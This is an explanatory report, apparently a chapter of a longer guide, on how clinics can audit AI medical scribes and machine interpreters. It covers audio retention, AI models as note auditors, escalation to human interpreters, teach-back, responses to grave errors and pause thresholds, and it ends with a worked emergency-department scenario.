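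### Keeping the audio until the audit is done

Reviewers need the recording because the transcript may already contain the error. AHDI recommends reviewing documents against the full audio when it is available. If the review happens after the clinician signs, the toolkit tells organisations to complete it before deleting the recordings.

Keeping recordings puts patients' privacy at risk. A recording contains the patient's voice, everything the clinician chose to leave out of the note, and sometimes a relative's private affairs. Someone could steal it, or a supplier could use it for another purpose, as the lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital alleges. Patients may also say less if they know the clinic keeps recordings, especially about domestic abuse, a subject on which few adults in the YouGov survey were comfortable with a scribe.

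A clinic can reduce this cost by keeping only the recordings it will check. The software would hold each recording until the clinician signs the note, select some at random, add the flagged ones that reviewers will check, and delete the rest. In the example above, the clinic would keep 500 of 10,000 recordings and delete those too once reviewers had settled any disagreements. The software would have to check for long pauses and text transcribed over silence before deleting any recordings.

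A fixed deletion date could defeat this plan. In the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, one note went unsigned for 146 days. A clinic that deletes recordings after a week would lose the audio for its slowest signers, who remember the visit least. It could keep the recording until the clinician signs or set a deadline for signing.

Patients should be able to refuse, but refusals can distort the sample. If people refuse most often when they talk about abuse or mental illness, the audit will have the least data on consultations where an error could be especially damaging. A clinic can at least count refusals by type of visit and report them with the results.

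Interpreters' professional norms conflict with audits more directly. On confidentiality, NCIHC prompts interpreters to ask whether their notes and any other records of the encounter can be "completely erased" when it ends. To check interpreted visits, a hospital would therefore need an agreement with its interpreters as well as the patient's consent. A second qualified interpreter could instead score a visit live, but they couldn't replay a sentence, and their presence may change how everyone behaves. Acted consultations avoid the privacy problem, but they lack the noise, interruptions and half-finished sentences of real ones, and a supplier that knows the script could prepare for it.

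### AI models as auditors

An AI model is an attractive auditor because it can read every note a clinic produces for a few hundred dollars, but the models that Fox and colleagues tested on notes with planted errors missed nearly all the omissions.

Asking models to answer yes or no to whether a note was accurate and complete did little good. They flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the accurate and complete ones. Asking eight times instead of once, requesting a score instead of a verdict and letting software rewrite the prompt changed how often the models flagged notes, but did not make the flags reliable. Letting the models reason more helped somewhat, but also widened the gap between additions and omissions.

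Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. The researchers tested two versions of this method.

| | Several steps, one check per fact | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Sound notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

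The version that checks facts one by one is more expensive, but it saves the reviewer time, because checking whether a note mentions an antibiotic allergy is much quicker than rereading the whole note. A physician, who was one of the study's authors, also preferred its verdict on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best simple prompt. When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, this version caught none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four.

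The version that checks one fact at a time was also poor at detecting additions, because an invented sentence doesn't reduce the number of true facts in the note. A clinic that uses it needs a separate check for unsupported statements.

The planted errors made the task easier to control but less like real work. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of those the earlier review had cleared. After the researchers reset its threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. The false alarm rates may be overstated, because some of the cleared notes probably had omissions that the first review had rejected or missed. Still, a clinic has to set its own threshold with notes that people have checked, rather than rely on the supplier's.

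Even then, a clinic can't determine its error rate from the model's flags. Suppose 500 of 10,000 notes have an important omission. With the reset threshold, the single prompt would flag about 161 of them and 494 sound notes, so about a quarter of the flags would be right and 339 notes with omissions would be missed. The clinic would see only that the model had flagged 6.55% of its notes. If it assumed false alarms on 5.2% of sound notes, it could calculate the correct omission rate of 5%, but it would get 9% if it assumed 4%, and 2% if it assumed 6%. The 5.2% estimate comes from about nine false alarms in 174 notes, too few to rule out 4% or 6%.

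An AI auditor is therefore most useful for building the targeted sample. It can read all the notes and pass its flags to human reviewers, while the rate should still come from the random sample. Running the single prompt on 10,000 notes would cost about $460 a year, much less than the reviewers' time.

An AI auditor that works from the transcript, as these models did, will also miss any error in the transcript. A clinic can run a second speech model on the stored audio and send reviewers the passages where the two transcripts differ. This check would miss errors that both models make, and it works only while the clinic keeps the recording.

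## Escalation rules: when a person must take over

An audit finds errors days or weeks after a visit. A clinic also needs rules for when staff should stop using the software during a visit and call a qualified interpreter, and a plan for responding when someone discovers a grave error.

### Conversations that should start with a qualified interpreter

American hospitals must offer a qualified interpreter, but a patient may accept a machine instead. Staff then have to decide which conversations are unsuitable for machine interpreting. In Haynes's *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026), civil rights lawyer Deeana Jang points out that federal rules don't clearly define a "critical" conversation. The SAFE AI Task Force (2025), an industry group that promotes responsible use of AI in interpreting, published a toolkit for scoring each use by risk and deciding when to switch to a human.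 According to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, the task force lets each organisation decide what counts as low or high risk.

One supplier, Opalite Health, has drawn its own lines. Haynes reports that it treats reminders and educational content as low risk, non-urgent clinical discussions as medium and complex or sensitive conversations as high, and that its system flags the last two groups for a person to review. In live speech the patient may already have acted on a sentence by the time someone corrects it, so a cautious clinic would start these conversations with an interpreter:

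- **Consent.** The patient has to understand the risks and alternatives before agreeing. Consent often also involves a written form, and Roat (2024), in *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting*, notes that AI interpreting can't read a document aloud in another language, as human interpreters do.
- **Doses and changes to medicines.** A patient may repeat a misheard dose for weeks.
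- **Psychiatric crisis.** The assessment depends on exact wording, such as the difference between suicidal thoughts and plans.
- **End-of-life talks.** Tone and pacing matter here, and LingualAI did worse on these than on content.
- **Languages the tool handles badly.** Google Translate made clinically significant errors in eight of 14 Burmese passages.

Fourteen passages are enough to rule a language out but too few to approve one, because the two errors in 14 Spanish passages are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 43%.

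Roat, whose guidance the NCIHC board ratified, also wants patients and clinicians to be able to decline AI every time a clinic uses it. Someone who accepts it for booking an appointment may not want it for test results.

### Signals that should stop the machine

Some conversations start safely and then go wrong. A long stretch without speech can make a speech model invent a sentence, and overlapping voices can make it drop one. The software may report low confidence, or the patient may give an answer that doesn't fit the question. Roat points out that human interpreters watch listeners for signs of confusion. When a machine interprets, the clinician has to watch for those signs instead.

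All four signals also occur when nothing is wrong. The table estimates how often this happens in a visit with 60 utterances, half of them the patient's. The frequencies in the second column are assumptions that a clinic should replace with its own measurements.

| Signal | Assumed frequency when interpreting is sound | Visits with at least one | Visits with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 seconds without speech | 2 per visit | 86% | 59% |
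| Two people talking at once | 2% of utterances | 70% | 34% |
| Very low confidence score | 1% of utterances | 45% | 12% |
| Answer that doesn't fit the question | 1% of the patient's utterances | 26% | 4% |

Most signals call for a smaller response than bringing in an interpreter, which would otherwise be needed at nearly every visit. During a long silence, the software can mute itself and discard any text it produced. When people talk over each other, the clinician can ask them to repeat themselves one at a time.

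An interpreter should take over after a second answer that doesn't fit, or after a single low-confidence sentence that contains a critical item. If ten of the 60 utterances contain a critical item, the second rule would trigger a call by chance in about 10% of visits, and the two rules together in about 13%. A clinic with 40 machine-interpreted visits a day would make about five unnecessary calls. Haynes gives prices of $2 to $5 a minute for telephone interpreting, so five ten-minute calls would cost $100 to $250, in addition to the time spent waiting for an interpreter.

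The lack of a warning is little evidence that a transcript or translation is accurate, because Whisper's confidence scores did poorly at identifying text it had invented, and fluent mistranslations often trigger no warning. When an interpreter takes over, they should go through the critical items again from the beginning, because the error that staff noticed may not have been the first.

### Teach-back and reading aloud

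Clinicians tend to overestimate how much patients understand. The review *Teach-back* cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly.

There is reasonable evidence that teach-back helps, but much less on how many errors it catches. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, doctors gave patients a one-page summary, explained it aloud and asked them to repeat it. Beforehand, only 41% of patients fully understood the changes to their medicines. Immediate recall improved. The doctors corrected misunderstandings on the spot but did not count them. They introduced the summary, the explanation and teach-back together, so the improvement can't be credited to teach-back alone.

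With a machine interpreter, the patient's answer passes through the same software, so teach-back can miss the same errors as back-translation. A check that doesn't depend on words avoids this. *Analysis of a Medication Safety Intervention in the Pediatric Emergency Department* describes staff who thought teach-back was the best method but too slow, so they switched to demonstrating the dose and added a picture of a filled syringe to the handout. A parent who draws up the right amount has shown that they understood it, regardless of the translation. Drawing up a dose would not reveal the Tylenol error, in which the interpreter changed six hours to four, but asking the patient to mark the times on a drawing of a clock would.

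Clinicians who use AI scribes can also catch errors by reading the medicines, doses, allergies and plan aloud from the draft note before the patient leaves. The patient could then object to an invented aspirin allergy, but may not notice that something is missing.

Evidence for this from other parts of the hospital is indirect. In *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, 92 surgical staff mostly agreed that repeating messages back reduces errors, but this was only their opinion. Many also saw lack of time as a barrier. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that trauma teams repeated back 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. The study followed an incident in which an incomplete order led to a young woman with O-negative blood receiving O-positive. It did not measure how many errors repeating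 orders back prevents.

Long checklists work poorly. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, only 55% of staff noticed a documented allergy, and the median participant completed one of seven double-checking steps. So a clinic should keep its checklist short and read it to the patient, who knows things the staff don't.

### After a grave error

When someone discovers a wrong dose, drug or allergy, a clinician should first call the patient that same day, with a qualified interpreter if needed, to explain the error and what to do now. Correcting the record is not enough, because the patient may have been misinformed even if the note is right, as in the Tylenol scene, where both scribes recorded the correct interval.

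If the note is wrong, the clinic should correct it without hiding the original and send the correction to everyone who received a copy. In the Alabama case, a nurse had already copied the wrong insulin dose onto an order form, so correcting the summary alone would not have helped.

Next, the clinic should look for the same fault in earlier notes. This is fairly easy when a scribe replaces one drug with another. If it wrote cetirizine for Cetraben, staff can search for every note that mentions cetirizine and compare each with the patient's prescriptions. If 200 notes mention the drug and 185 match a prescription, staff need to check the other 15. The search should go back at least to the last software update, so the clinic needs the supplier to tell it when updates happen. Staff can't find omissions by searching the notes for a word, so they need to check the transcript or recording, or ask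 patients.

The clinic also has to decide whether to pause the product, and it should pause as little of it as possible. If only the medicines list is unreliable, clinicians can write it themselves. Turning off the whole scribe sends clinicians back to typing or dictation, which also produce errors.

### How many errors should trigger a pause

Suppose a clinic checks 100 random notes a month and wants to keep grave errors below 1%. The table shows how often different triggers would fire for products with true error rates of 0.5% and 3%, assuming that reviewers catch every error.

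| Grave errors in the monthly sample | Chance in a month, true rate 0.5% | Chance at least once in a year, true rate 0.5% | Chance in a month, true rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 39% | 99.8% | 95% |
| Two or more | 9% | 68% | 81% |
| Three or more | 1.4% | 16% | 58% |

A clinic that paused its scribe after every error would almost certainly pause an acceptable product within a year, and staff would soon stop taking the rule seriously. If the clinic waited for three errors, it would miss a bad product in four months out of ten. A graded response works better. One error should lead to the call, the correction and the search, two to an extra sample within days, and three to a pause.

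Two errors of the same kind also warrant a pause, because they suggest a fault in the product. If the 0.5% is spread evenly over ten kinds of error, two of the same kind would occur by chance in only about 1.2% of months.

A single error justifies a pause if it seriously harms a patient or recurs when staff replay the recording. If a fault occurs one time in ten, ten replays have a 65% chance of reproducing it, and 30 replays have a 96% chance. A clinic that has deleted the audio can't run this test.

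The same test helps decide when to restart. The supplier should explain the cause, and the repaired product should process the original recording 30 times without the fault. Staff can then check 100 new notes of the kind that failed, such as those mentioning skin creams. If none contains the fault, the fault rate in such notes is probably below 3%. Requiring 300 random notes without a grave error would be too strict a condition for restarting, because a product with a true grave-error rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time.

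### What the published guidance covers

Professional bodies and regulators agree that a person should be able to take over and that hospitals should report errors, but they leave most of the details to each hospital.

NHS England asks hospitals to keep a log of hazards and decide how they will detect, report and manage serious incidents. Staff should report safety concerns through local systems that feed the national database, Learn from Patient Safety Events. Concerns about medical devices should also go to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Most ordinary scribes have not been medical devices since July 2026, so it is less clear that this route covers them.

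In the United States, Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends treating AI errors like other patient safety events, reporting them to leadership and the supplier, and sharing details, without names, through an independent body. It suggests frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and only periodic checks for those that help with documentation. A scribe belongs in the first group, although it helps with documentation, because the next clinician makes decisions from its notes.

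ECRI extended its free, confidential reporting network to AI errors and near misses in 2026. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and issue hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when they identify a risk. The hazard reports could alert hospitals to faults that affect every user of a product.

| Source | Handing over to a person | After an error |
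|---|---|---|
| Roat, for NCIHC | Right to decline AI each time; a protocol for switching during a session | Track interpreting errors; agree how to complain to the supplier |
| SAFE AI Task Force | Risk scores, rules for escalation and human backup | Left to the organisation |
| NHS England | Clinician reviews every output | Local and national incident reports |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Left to the organisation | Internal report, notice to the supplier, anonymous sharing |
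| ECRI | Outside its scope | Investigation and hazard reports |

Neither NHS England nor the two American bodies set an error rate at which a hospital should suspend a product. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the error. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly quality and safety leaders, 31% said that in the past year they had seen an AI output they believed was wrong, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision.

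### The cost of waiting

Sending every difficult conversation to a qualified interpreter is safest only if one is available. In the 2012 study by Flores and colleagues, using an untrained interpreter was about as risky as using none, and both were riskier than using a professional. *Language Equity for Pediatric Patients in the Emergency Department* (2026) reports that emergency departments tend to underestimate how urgently patients with a language barrier need care, and that these patients stay longer and return more often.

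Contra Costa Health in California has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. Staff told Haynes that nights are especially difficult, that calls often drop, and that patients in emergency and labour have spoken languages that even its telephone service couldn't cover. The county requires a person to check all direct communication with patients, but gives clinicians limited discretion in emergencies when no interpreter is available.

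Many people would accept a machine in that situation. In a CSA Research survey included in the SAFE AI Task Force's slides, 44% of 2,256 answers were in agreement that a machine is better than no interpreter. *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026), from Boostlingo, which sells AI interpreting, reports that about three quarters of 123 healthcare leaders would consider AI for routine, lower-risk conversations once the wait passed five minutes. That limit is reasonable for directions to the X-ray department but a poor one for a new prescription.

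NCIHC (2025) warns that AI can seem an appealing "quick fix" when no interpreter is available. A hospital that lets staff use AI whenever they have to wait for an interpreter has less reason to pay for interpreters at night. The hospital should therefore log each use, with the language and the length of the wait, and review the total number of uses every month.

### A night visit with no interpreter

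Suppose a 63-year-old woman who speaks only Burmese arrives at an American emergency department at 2:10 a.m., holding her chest. Her adult son speaks some English. The telephone interpreting service expects to have a Burmese interpreter available in 40 minutes.

The nurse books that interpreter at once and tries a second supplier. Haynes notes that suppliers count a language as covered even when it has few interpreters and long waits, so the hospital should have tested its night cover. Meanwhile, staff record the woman's heart rhythm, take blood and treat her as urgent, because none of this requires a full history.

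Even in an emergency, a doctor needs to know about allergies, bleeding and current medicines before giving aspirin. The HHS Office for Civil Rights allows an untrained adult to interpret temporarily when someone's safety is in imminent danger and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. When a qualified interpreter arrives, they must confirm or supplement what was said. The same conditions apply when a child interprets. The office also accepts machine translation in an emergency if a qualified person checks it later.

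Neither the app nor the son is reliable alone, so the doctor uses both for the few questions that can't wait. She holds up the aspirin packet and asks one short question at a time, first through the app and then through the son, and the woman nods or shakes her head. If the two answers disagree, the doctor treats the allergy as unknown rather than assuming there isn't one. If the app and the son each gave a wrong answer one time in ten and their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time and they would disagree 18% of the time. The real risk of two wrong answers is higher than 1%, because the woman could misunderstand the question both times.

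The hospital must have already approved the app. The free version of Google Translate doesn't meet American health privacy rules, according to Haynes. The doctor also saves private questions, such as those about abuse, for the interpreter, because the son is in the room.

The doctor writes in the note that the history came through an app and a relative and is unconfirmed. This warning matters more if a scribe is running, because the scribes that Rabotin and colleagues tested often copied an interpreter's mistakes about the patient's words. The doctor also postpones asking for consent to anything that can wait.

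The interpreter joins at 2.50 a.m. and the doctor repeats every critical question. The woman says that aspirin once made her stomach bleed, which neither the app nor her son had conveyed. The doctor corrects the note, reconsiders the treatment and reports the missed history as a safety event, even if it caused no harm.

If the tests are normal and the woman can go home, she gets her instructions through the interpreter, with teach-back. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes a study in which patients with professional interpretation were likely to receive complete discharge teaching, but staff still missed dosing, warning signs and follow-up. The doctor therefore asks her to show when she will take each tablet and say what would make her come back.
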